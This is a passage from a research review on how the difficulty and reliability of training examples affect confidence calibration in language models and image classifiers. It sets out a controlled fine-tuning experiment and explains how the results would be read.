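The closest comparison of hard and easy examples uses in-context learning rather than fine-tuning. In in-context learning, a language model picks up a task from a few solved examples in its prompt, without any change to its weights. *Which Examples to Annotate for In-Context Learning?* (Mavromatis, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2023) introduces AdaICL, a method for deciding which examples are worth paying people to label.

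AdaICL has the model label every example in a pool and takes the probability of the chosen label as the model's confidence. The half of the pool with the lowest confidence counts as hard. AdaICL then picks hard examples that closely resemble many other hard examples, and people label them. This cycle repeats until the labelling budget runs out. For each test question, the prompt contains the most similar labelled examples.

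For comparison, the team made a version that picked easy examples surrounded by hard ones. With hard examples, ECE fell from 0.20–0.30 to about 0.1. With easy examples, the model tended to be overconfident, with most of its confidences near the top of the scale.

This result comes from one snapshot on each of two datasets: the seventh iteration on AGNews (news stories to sort by topic) and the second on SST2 (film-review excerpts to label as positive or negative). Both used the 1.3-billion-parameter GPT-Neo. ECE changed abruptly at some iterations, so other snapshots might have shown a different gap. The test sets had only 256 examples, so even a perfectly calibrated model would have an ECE of roughly 0.05 by chance. The ECE comparison also had no baseline of randomly chosen examples, so the gap may exist because training on easy examples worsened calibration, rather than because training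 on hard ones improved it.

One advantage of the comparison over Wang and colleagues' experiment with unknown data is that AdaICL measures difficulty without using the correct answers. Wang and colleagues chose questions that the model got wrong.

But the result probably doesn't carry over to fine-tuning, because a prompt affects confidence in a different way. Mavromatis and colleagues draw on a theory in which the model's prediction is roughly a weighted average of the labels in the prompt:

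prediction = Σᵢ yᵢ · K(x, xᵢ) / Σᵢ K(x, xᵢ)

Here x is the test question, yᵢ is the label of example xᵢ, and K is the model's measure of how similar x and xᵢ are. If a prompt contains five reviews equally similar to the test question, four positive and one negative, the prediction is 80% positive. Easy examples that resemble each other will usually share a label, which pushes the average towards 100%. Hard examples are more likely to have mixed labels. This could explain the lower confidence, although the team did not test it. Fine-tuning only on correct answers provides no conflicting labels to lower confidence.

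### Image classifiers that are less confident on hard images

Two methods for image classifiers improve calibration by discouraging confidence on hard training images. In *Learning Sample Difficulty from Pre-trained Models for Reliable Prediction*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2023) measured difficulty with CLIP, a separate model trained on 400 million captioned images. An image counts as hard if CLIP places it far from the average image of its category, compared with its distance from the average of all images. They trained the classifier with the loss

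loss = −ln p − α · s · H

where p is the probability of the right category, s is a difficulty weight between 0 and 1, and H is the entropy of the classifier's probabilities. The last term rewards the classifier for being less certain, and the reward is larger for harder images.

This lowers the confidence that minimizes the training loss, which is normally 100% for every image. With 1,000 categories and the team's chosen α of 0.2, that confidence is about 66% for an image with a weight of 1 and about 97% for one with a weight of 0.5, if the other categories share the remaining probability equally.

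| Dataset | ECE, ordinary training | ECE, same penalty for every image | ECE, penalty weighted by difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 4.0% | 3.2% | 1.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | 7.3% | 4.1% | 3.4% |
| ImageNet | 5.3% | 3.7% | 1.6% |

Accuracy rose slightly on all three datasets. AUROC also rose only slightly, from 0.863 to 0.875 on CIFAR-100 and from 0.860 to 0.865 on ImageNet, so most of the benefit was in the level of confidence. On ImageNet, the weighted penalty worked about equally well at every strength from 0.05 to 0.30, while the uniform penalty made the classifier underconfident at the highest strength, raising ECE to 33%. This difference probably exaggerates the value of knowing which images are hard. The weights are scaled to the hardest image in the dataset, so most images may get only a small part of the penalty.

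*Selective Learning* (Han, Yang and colleagues, 2024) took a more drastic approach, dynamic regularisation (DREG). At each training step, DREG ranks the images in the batch by their loss and treats those with the highest losses, about a fifth of the batch in some experiments, as beyond the classifier's ability. It ignores the labels of these images and trains the classifier to give every category the same probability. It trains on the remaining images in the ordinary way.

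Both methods are an imperfect match for the claim about hard but reliable examples. They keep the whole training set, so their gains come from changing the loss, not from selecting hard examples. They also hold confidence down on hard images, whereas fine-tuning a model on its correct answers to hard questions raises its confidence in those answers.

### Dropping the hardest images

The DREG experiments also test selection directly. In one version, the team dropped the images with the highest losses from each batch and trained normally on the rest. Another version used focal loss, an older method that keeps every image but gives the hard ones more weight. It multiplies each image's loss by (1 − p)^γ, where p is the probability of the right category and γ is a positive constant. The table shows ECE with ordinary data augmentation, which makes small random changes to the training images, such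 as cropping and flipping.

| Dataset | Ordinary training | Hardest images dropped | Focal loss | DREG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, two categories relabelled at random | 14.2% | 18.5% | 16.3% | 3.8% |
| CIFAR-100, 20 categories relabelled at random | 23.8% | 24.3% | 18.3% | 9.5% |
| ImageNet objects, some with altered backgrounds | 4.8% | 8.9% | 1.5% | 1.0% |
| Food photographs | 4.8% | 6.2% | 1.3% | 3.7% |
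| Tissue scans from a new hospital | 8.7% | 12.3% | 3.5% | 6.4% |

Dropping the hardest images gave a higher ECE than ordinary training on all five datasets, with or without stronger augmentation. The differences in the first two rows are within the variation between runs, but the ImageNet result is clearer. Accuracy was about 86% either way, but excess AURC rose from 1.23% to 1.70%, so the classifier also became worse at ranking its right answers above its wrong ones.

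This finding supports keeping hard examples in the training set, but it is also evidence against a correctness filter. The images with the highest losses are those whose labels the classifier gives the lowest probability, so they include many that it gets wrong. Dropping them therefore resembles keeping only the examples a model answers correctly. The relabelled images show why this can cause overconfidence. In the CIFAR-10 version, images from two categories received random labels from the other eight, so the right confidence in any of those eight labels is 12.5%. Dropping these images removes the examples that would train the classifier to give such low confidence.

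Han and colleagues' results for focal loss are closer to a test of training on hard examples, and they are mixed. Focal loss lowered ECE on four of the five datasets with ordinary augmentation, but on only one with strong augmentation. On the tissue scans, strong augmentation alone had reduced ECE to 4.6%, and adding focal loss raised it to 12.9%. The classifier was right 92.3% of the time, so overconfidence could account for at most 7.7 points of that calibration error, and the rest must be underconfidence. Giving hard images more weight seems to lower confidence in general, which helps only if the classifier was too confident to begin with. Focal loss also changes how much each image influences training as the classifier learns, so even the improvements in ECE are not due purely to choosing harder data.

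### Hard examples and accuracy in fine-tuning

Whether fine-tuning closes the gap between confidence and accuracy depends partly on how much accuracy improves. Several studies from 2025 and 2026 examine how the difficulty of training data affects accuracy or answer quality. The results below include no measure of calibration, so they cannot show whether confidence rose more or less than accuracy.

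The most favourable result for hard examples comes from machine translation. *SalamandraTA at WMT 2026 Terminology Shared Task* (2026) reports training a model to translate specified terms correctly, using either hard or easy examples. Both sets were the same size and had passed the same quality checks. Accuracy on the terms was 78.7% after training on easy examples and 89.9% after training on hard ones. The gain was largest for translation from English to Russian, at 15.7 points, even though the terminology data contained no Russian. Training on a set with only a quarter hard examples produced 71% of the average gain, so most of the benefit remained without discarding the easy ones.

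This design varied difficulty while keeping answer quality roughly constant, as a test of the claim about difficulty requires. The results also show that learning from hard examples can carry over to new cases, as it did with MaybeKnown questions. However, the quality checks applied to the translations in the dataset, so they don't show that the model could already produce those translations.

Other studies found less benefit from hard examples. *Limits of Difficulty Scaling* (2026) used reinforcement learning to train small models on mathematics problems with five levels of difficulty. A model with 1.5 billion parameters got 29.0% of level-four problems right after training on only the three easiest levels, compared with 24.9% after training on all five. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (Kordi, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) ranked the questions in six datasets by difficulty,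 using the answers of thousands of language models. Neither easy nor hard training data consistently improved results across the whole range of test difficulty.

The amount of training data may explain some of this disagreement. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned models on mathematics problems at seven levels of difficulty, measured by the length of the worked solution, with between 1,000 and 128,000 examples per set. For each amount of data, accuracy was highest at an intermediate difficulty, which rose as the amount of data grew. In a separate test, removing the hardest 10% of examples helped when the training set was small and hurt when it was large.

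They explain this with a bound on the average loss on test questions, which in simplified form is

test loss ≤ training loss + C · √(KL / 2n) + C · TV

Here n is the number of training examples, C is the largest possible loss, KL measures how far fine-tuning moves the model from its starting point, and TV measures how much the training questions differ from the test questions. Harder training data may resemble a difficult test more closely, which lowers the last term, but learning it may require larger changes to the model, which raises the middle one. Four times as much data halves the middle term if KL stays the same, so larger changes raise the bound less when there is more data. Liu and colleagues present the idea that hard data requires larger changes as an interpretation, and the bound does not prove it.

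They did not measure calibration, but one of their results suggests a risk. On artificial arithmetic problems, training on a small set of very hard examples lowered accuracy at every level of test difficulty, even though the training loss had levelled off. Such a model may have become more confident while getting more questions wrong. The same could happen when training on only a few thousand hard but reliable examples, although training on problems the model can already solve should change it less.

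### Coverage and dependability

A set of hard examples may also be too narrow. Pandia and colleagues fine-tuned two models on subsets of three multiple-choice datasets, choosing examples by five measures of difficulty. Random selection often did as well or better. To find out why, they clustered the training examples by the model's internal representations and measured how closely each subset matched the full dataset's distribution across the clusters. Subsets with better coverage tended to give higher accuracy, with rank correlations of 0.71 to 0.90 in absolute value. Some correlation is expected because the analysis pooled subsets of different sizes, and larger subsets have better coverage and also give higher accuracy.

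A more direct test supports the same conclusion. Taking one random example from each cluster matched or beat random selection in most cases, while taking the hardest example from each cluster brought no further gain and sometimes did worse. These experiments measured accuracy and, for some tasks, exact matches or working code, but not calibration. AdaICL's accuracy results also favour coverage. When sorting questions by type, the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J reached 36% accuracy with the examples it was least sure of, 49% with random ones, and 52% with AdaICL, which selects for both difficulty and coverage.

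In *D3*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) started with a small set of examples and repeatedly added the one with the highest product of three scores: diversity (its distance from the examples already chosen), difficulty for the model, and dependability. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on 5% of each dataset, and another language model compared its answers with those of a version trained on all the data. In this comparison, a score above 1 favours the model trained on the smaller set.

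| Selection method | Alpaca | Alpaca-GPT4 | WizardLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three criteria | 1.27 | 1.19 | 1.11 |
| Without difficulty | 1.08 | 1.03 | 1.01 |
| Without dependability | 1.12 | 1.12 | 1.06 |
| Without diversity | 0.38 | 0.83 | 0.85 |

Removing either difficulty or dependability from *D3*'s three criteria made the answers worse. *D3* comes closer than the other studies here to separating difficulty from reliability, but it did not measure calibration, and its criteria differ from those in the claim. Dependability is a teacher model's rating of an instruction and its response, which can be high even if the model being trained would always fail. The difficulty score is high when the model being trained gives the training response a low probability and is confident in something else. The score deliberately gives less weight to words the model is merely unsure about. *D3* therefore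 favours confident mistakes over hard but reliable examples.

### From classifiers and prompts to fine-tuned language models

The finding most likely to carry over from image classifiers to language models is that dropping the examples a model fits worst can make it overconfident. Both kinds of model train on cross-entropy, and in both this filter removes evidence of the model's failures. The size of the effect may be quite different, because two of the image classifiers started from random weights and the others learned a new set of categories, whereas a language model usually begins fine-tuning with much of the relevant knowledge and may see each example only once or twice.

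The choice of which examples to discourage confidence on transfers less easily from image classifiers to language models. The image methods limit confidence on hard examples, but CogCalib improved calibration in language models by limiting it on known ones. This may be because image classifiers can memorise mislabelled or ambiguous pictures, while fine-tuned language models can keep gaining confidence in answers they already know. The two approaches conflict on hard but reliable examples, which are hard by one measure and known by the other.

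## What else moves calibration, and what a fair test requires

CogCalib and the image methods support opposite recommendations about hard but reliable examples, and only an experiment that trains on such examples can show which is right. The result would be easy to misread because other factors affect calibration as much as the choice of training examples does. The difficulty of the test has one of the largest effects.

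### The hard-easy effect

Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, asked eleven language models from 2024 and 2025 to state their confidence on six sets of questions. Their confidence averaged 88%, but they were right 79% of the time. The gap depended heavily on the questions. The models tended to be overconfident on logic puzzles from a law school entrance exam, where their accuracy averaged 59%. On science trivia and reading comprehension, where they did well, all but the smallest model were underconfident. Psychologists have seen the same pattern in people since the 1970s and call it the hard-easy effect.

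Logic puzzles and science trivia differ in more than difficulty, so the team designed a task, LifeEval, that varies difficulty and little else. Each prompt gives a person's sex and current age. The model predicts the person's age at death and gives the probability that this prediction is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. US life tables give the real probability for any prediction.

The table shows the averages for the hardest and easiest versions of the task. The last column shows what would happen if fine-tuning lowered every stated confidence by ten points and changed nothing else.

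| Guess must be within | Real chance of being right | Stated confidence | Gap | Gap after a ten-point drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 9.6% | 34.2% | +24.6 | +14.6 |
| 20 years | 92.0% | 80.5% | −11.5 | −21.5 |

The drop would look like a ten-point improvement in calibration on a test with only the hard questions, and an equally large decline on one with only the easy questions. If the test had equal numbers of both, the average size of the gap would stay at 18 points, and if three-quarters of the questions were hard, it would fall from 21 points to 16. A researcher could therefore report an improvement, a decline or no effect from the same fine-tuned model, depending on the mix of questions. A uniform rise in confidence would instead worsen calibration on the hard questions and improve it on the easy ones.

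Michael and colleagues attribute the effect to noise. Confidence follows difficulty less closely than accuracy does, so it stays too high when questions get harder and too low when they get easier. They measured this with the slope of overconfidence against difficulty, which is about 1 when confidence doesn't change with difficulty at all and 0 when it follows difficulty perfectly. Claude Haiku 3, an older model, had a slope of 0.996. The average was 0.17 for the five models marketed as reasoning models and 0.73 for the other six. This slope would be a useful measure in a fine-tuning experiment because it doesn't change if every confidence rises or falls by the same amount.

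A poorly chosen difficulty measure can also create the effect artificially. Suppose a model has a 70% chance of answering each question correctly and always states 70% confidence. If a researcher asks each question once and labels the ones the model missed as hard, it will seem 70 points overconfident on hard questions and 30 points underconfident on easy ones, although it is perfectly calibrated. The difficulty measure must not depend on the answers being scored. LifeEval meets this condition because its difficulty comes from the life tables.

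### Comparing models on equally hard questions

Giving two fine-tuned models the same test does not fully control for difficulty, because the questions are easier for a model that has learned more. Comparisons of a model's confidence across languages have the same problem, and *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (Grimbly, 2026) shows how much their results can depend on how researchers adjust for difficulty.

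Grimbly tested seven models on 500 multiple-choice questions in English and in translations into 16 African languages. The models were about half as accurate in the African languages, and their token-probability confidence was much worse at separating right answers from wrong ones (AUROC 0.60, compared with 0.82 in English). Either their confidence was less informative in those languages, or the questions were harder.

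To find out, Grimbly ranked the English questions by how often 5,226 other models had got them wrong, then removed the easiest until English accuracy matched African accuracy. The AUROC gap almost vanished, because confidence ranks answers poorly on hard questions in English too, with an AUROC of only 0.54 on the hardest tenth. As a control, Grimbly instead matched accuracy by discarding correct English answers at random, and the gap stayed the same. The gap therefore shrank because the remaining questions were harder, not because accuracy was lower.

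Comparing the languages within ten bands of equal English difficulty gave a different answer. Between 54% and 91% of the gap remained, depending on how Grimbly scored difficulty and weighted the bands. But the models were less accurate in the African languages in almost every band, so this comparison is also inconclusive. Calibration error (ECE) was 0.19 higher in the African languages than on all the English questions, but 0.09 lower than on the hardest English ones.

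A fine-tuning experiment runs the same risk if training on hard examples raises accuracy. Across 287 pairs of models and languages in Grimbly's data, AUROC rose by about 0.06 for every ten points of accuracy. If fine-tuning raised accuracy by ten points and AUROC by 0.06, the model might be no better at judging its answers than other models with the same accuracy. Grimbly recommends reporting both the raw difference and one adjusted for difficulty, since matching on accuracy alone can hide a real difference. For fine-tuning, this means sorting the test questions into difficulty bands before any training and comparing the models within each band as well as overall.

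### How far ordinary fine-tuning moves confidence

Fine-tuning can change confidence a great deal without any selection of hard examples. *Confident in a Confidence Score* reports results for six models fine-tuned on translation, question answering and mathematics, with 12 ways of scoring confidence, for a total of 216 combinations. The ranking of outputs by confidence improved in 104 combinations (47 significantly) and got worse in 112 (43 significantly). These are changes in discrimination, because the measure was the prediction rejection ratio (PRR).

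The nearly even split probably comes partly from how the paper counts. Some of the 12 scores, such as entropy, are higher when the model is less sure, and the paper does not reverse their sign. When fine-tuning improves the ranking by token probability, the ranking by entropy usually improves too, but the results table shows this as a decline of almost the same size. For BART, an older and much smaller model, the changes on translation were +0.209 for token probability and −0.208 for entropy. By my count of the published table, the ranking by token probability improved in 13 of the 18 pairs of model and task, and four of the five declines were on mathematics.

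Over ten epochs (passes through the training data), PRR fell by as much as 0.290 from one epoch to the next, on a scale where 0 is random and 1 is perfect. When the researchers compared the first epoch with the final model, 110 of the 216 combinations had got worse, but only two of those declines were statistically significant, because the large changes were seldom consistent across the three runs. Someone who trained one model, stopped at one epoch and chose one confidence score could therefore have found almost any result.

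The type of confidence also matters. Fine-tuning tended to raise token-probability confidence even on outputs that had not improved. It tended to lower scores based on agreement between several outputs, even when the outputs had improved.

Instruction tuning, the further training that turns a pretrained model into an assistant, doesn't consistently improve or worsen calibration either. *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (Ganesh, Dozier and Seals, 2026) compared eight pretrained models with their instruction-tuned versions on 500 requests to a voice assistant. ECE was higher after tuning in five pairs and lower in three. For Qwen2.5-7B, it fell from 0.173 to 0.066, a larger improvement than many calibration methods achieve.

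The amount of training data seems to affect calibration less than one might expect. In *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need*, Khan and Misri (2026) fine-tuned Laya, a model that gives a probability for each option without writing any text, on sets of 143 to 2,818 examples. ECE varied between 4.1% and 9.6%, with no steady trend as the sets grew. It differed about as much between set sizes as between seeds, the numbers that fix the random choices in a run. On the full set, four seeds gave almost identical accuracy, but two runs still typically disagreed on 9.5% of the test questions.

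Repetition had a much clearer effect. Training on the same 143 examples for 54 epochs instead of four raised ECE from 6.7% to 20.6%, while accuracy rose by only 1.9 points, which could be chance. If a researcher makes up for having few hard examples by repeating them, the repetition alone may leave the model badly calibrated.

Wrong labels changed calibration in the opposite direction. With clean labels, Laya was 6.6 points overconfident. After Khan and Misri replaced 10% of the labels with random wrong ones, it was 4.6 points underconfident, though ECE hardly moved, from 7.0% to 6.4%. With 20% wrong labels, it was 12.3 points underconfident. Some of this shift may come from Laya's training program, which fits its temperatures on examples with the same share of wrong labels. Still, hard questions probably have more mistakes in their answer keys than easy ones. When hard and easy examples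 are compared, a fall in confidence caused by wrong labels could look like an effect of difficulty unless the comparison accounts for those mistakes.

### Noise in measured pass rates

Selecting the examples introduces errors of its own. If a model has a true pass rate of q and makes n independent attempts, the measured pass rate has a standard deviation of

√(q(1 − q) / n)

With ten attempts and a true pass rate of 0.5, the standard error of the measured pass rate is 0.16, so results of 0.3 and 0.7 are both common. Suppose a researcher counts a question as hard but reliable if its measured pass rate is between 60% and 80%. The table shows how often questions with different true pass rates would qualify.

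| True pass rate | Qualifies with 10 attempts | Qualifies with 40 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 37% | 13% |
| 70% | 70% | 88% |
| 90% | 26% | 4% |
| 95% | 9% | under 0.1% |

These errors matter more when few questions are of middling difficulty, as in Cacioli's trivia data. For example, a pool of 1,000 questions might include 600 with a true pass rate of 95%, 100 with 70% and 300 with 5%. With ten attempts each, about 70 of the questions at 70% would qualify for the "hard" set, but so would about 52 of those at 95%. More than two-fifths of the set would then be easy questions. If each question contributes equally to the result, comparing this set with a purely easy one would show less than three-fifths of the real effect of difficulty, and a modest effect could be hard to distinguish from the variation between seeds.

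The same noise does little harm when pass rates serve as training targets. Li, Shung and Stadie (2026), in *Each Insufficient in Its Own Way*, trained models to predict their chance of success, using pass rates over ten attempts per case as targets. Some targets were too high and others too low, but these errors average out, so the expected loss is still lowest when the model predicts the true chance. They note that more attempts would make the targets more precise. The errors don't average out in this way when pass rates are used to select questions, because each question is either included or excluded.

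Forty attempts per question would nearly solve the problem, but a two-stage procedure works almost as well with about a third as many attempts. The researcher can sample ten attempts at every question, then 30 fresh attempts at the 122 or so questions that qualified, and judge those questions by the fresh attempts alone. This keeps about 59 of the genuinely hard but reliable questions and almost none of the easy ones. Researchers should publish the fresh pass rates so that readers can see how hard each training set really was.

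### Crossing difficulty with reliability

A decisive experiment has to vary difficulty and reliability separately. It can measure difficulty by the share of attempts that agree on the most common answer, which needs no answer key, and reliability by whether that answer is right. Pass rate cannot measure both, since a low pass rate would make a question both hard and unreliable. The two separate measures give four kinds of question, which are easy or hard, and reliable or unreliable.

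| | Most common answer is right | Most common answer is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 60–80% of attempts agree | Hard but reliable | Hard and unreliable |
| At least 95% of attempts agree | Easy and reliable | Confidently wrong |

The researcher fine-tunes a separate copy of the same model on each of the four selected sets. A fifth copy trains on a random subset of the whole pool, because all four selected sets might do worse than no selection. The comparison should also include the original model, because even the best set might have made calibration worse.

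Wang and colleagues compared HighlyKnown and Unknown questions, which roughly covers only the bottom row. Testing the top row would separate the effect of being unsure from that of being wrong.

Two differences bear most directly on the claim. If E is a model's calibration error after training,

effect of difficulty = E(hard but reliable) − E(easy and reliable)

effect of reliability = E(hard but reliable) − E(hard and unreliable)

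A negative value supports the claim in each case. The confidently wrong set shows whether difficulty has the same effect when the model's usual answer is wrong.

The training answers should come from the answer key in all four sets, in one fixed format. If they came from the model, the sets on the right would contain mostly false answers, and the experiment could not separate the effect of what the model already knew from the effect of training on false answers. Someone should also check the labels, particularly on the right, where errors are most likely. A separate experiment could repeat the left column with the model's own correct answers, since developers would probably use the method that way.

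Finding enough questions may be the hardest part. In Cacioli's data, at most 7% of the trivia questions could count as hard but reliable. At that rate, a set of 1,000 would need a pool of about 14,000 questions, and matching the sets by topic would require more.

### Keeping the training sets comparable

The easy and hard sets should have the same number of examples from each topic. Otherwise a difference in subject matter could be mistaken for a difference in difficulty, since models know some subjects much better than others. *Confident in a Confidence Score* reports that, on question answering and mathematics, fine-tuned models were slightly more confident on test questions that resembled their training data. If the easy set were mostly geography, it could raise confidence on geography questions for that reason alone.

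A fair test should match answer length because length affects both training and measurement. If each token has a probability of 95%, a two-token answer has a total probability of about 90%, while a ten-token answer has about 60%. Ganesh and colleagues list this sensitivity to length as a limitation of their confidence scores. Longer answers also give the model more tokens to learn from at each training step.

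When two training sets have the same number of examples, the same number of epochs also means the same number of training steps. When the sets differ in size, a researcher has to compare them at equal epochs and again at equal steps. Li and colleagues did this when they compared training on cases with complete evidence against training on cases with varying amounts of evidence, sometimes too little to answer. The varied cases gave better results on every measure both ways, so extra training is unlikely to explain the gain.

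Models take longer to learn unfamiliar answers, so models given equal training may not learn their examples equally well. The researcher should save each model at several points and publish the whole curve of accuracy and calibration. For the main comparison, the researcher should choose the stopping point by a rule set in advance, such as the lowest log loss on a separate set of questions. Scores can change so much between epochs that choosing afterwards would make it too easy to pick the best-looking result.

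One run per set is not enough. In Sumit and colleagues' self-training experiment, the gap between confidence and accuracy had a standard deviation of about two points across three similar runs. With that much variation, one run of each kind could not distinguish a real difference of less than about 5.5 points from chance. Five runs of each would lower that threshold to about three points. Each run should use a new seed and a new sample of questions from its category, so that the result does not depend on a single sample.

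If the training answers include confidence percentages, each training set also needs a copy with the percentages shuffled among its questions, as in Cacioli's experiment. Any improvement that remains after shuffling comes from the format or the average percentage.

### Testing the trained models

The main test should contain the mixture of easy and hard questions that users would ask. The researcher should report the signed gap, ECE, Brier score and AUROC for each band of difficulty, with the bands defined by other models' error rates. Separate tests should cover the training topics and new topics, because confidence that matches accuracy on the first may not match it on the second. The researcher should also report token-probability and stated confidence separately, and name one of them in advance as the main outcome.

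A fair test should report all of these results before and after temperature scaling, or Platt scaling for stated confidence. Li and colleagues' results show why. On hospital cases of abdominal disease, their method reduced the Brier score of Kimi K2.6, a large open-weight model, from 0.219 to 0.105. Platt scaling of the original confidence alone reduced it to 0.124, so about five-sixths of the improvement needed no fine-tuning. But Platt scaling left AUROC at 0.686, so the increase to 0.844 with their method required fine-tuning.

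Rescaling can also lower calibration error without making confidence more useful. When Grimbly applied Platt scaling in each African language, average ECE fell from 0.43 to about 0.05. But if a model had to keep its error rate as low as in English, it could answer only about 7.5% of the questions, the same as before rescaling. With a perfect ranking of the same answers, it could have answered about half.

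Every model's temperature must be fitted on the same questions, and there should be many of them. Khan and Misri's smallest training set left only 14 examples for fitting temperatures. With so few, two models' temperatures could differ by chance and create a difference in calibration that the training examples did not cause.

Paired bootstrap intervals then show how uncertain each difference is. The researcher draws a new test set of the same size by sampling questions from the original with replacement, scores both models on it, and records the difference between them. After about 2,000 repetitions, the middle 95% of the differences form the interval. Using the same questions for both models removes much of the noise, because a draw with many hard questions affects both. If a question appears in several languages or with its options in several orders, all its versions must stay together,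 as in Grimbly's analysis. The researcher should also resample the training runs, because resampling only the questions ignores differences between seeds.

### Results that would support or refute the claim

The most direct sign of success would be a larger rise in confidence on right answers than on wrong ones after training on hard but reliable examples. The table lists the main possible results for this set.

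| Result for hard but reliable examples | Interpretation |
|---|---|
| Better calibrated than the original model and every other set, in each band of test difficulty, with better ranking after temperature scaling | Strong support for the claim |
| Better calibrated only before temperature scaling | The examples corrected the overall level of confidence, which one fitted number could also do |
| Better on easy tests but worse on hard ones | Confidence rose in general, which counts against the claim |
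| Better than easy and reliable examples, but no better than hard and unreliable ones | Difficulty helps, but reliability adds nothing |
| Better than hard and unreliable examples, but no better than easy and reliable ones | Reliability helps, but difficulty adds nothing |
| No better than a random subset | Selecting these examples is not worth the effort |

The experiment should include at least one model that starts out underconfident and one that starts out overconfident. If training on hard but reliable examples failed to improve calibration even in the underconfident model, that would be strong evidence against the claim. If it improved calibration in that model and worsened it in the overconfident one, the claim would hold only for underconfident models, and a developer would have to measure the signed gap between confidence and accuracy before deciding whether to use such examples.

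A result that is not statistically significant would refute the claim only if the confidence interval were narrow. If the interval for the difference in ECE between the hard but reliable set and the random subset ran from −0.5 to +0.5 points, any benefit would be too small to justify collecting the examples. An interval from −4 to +4 points would leave the question open, and an interval that wide is likely with only one or two runs per set.
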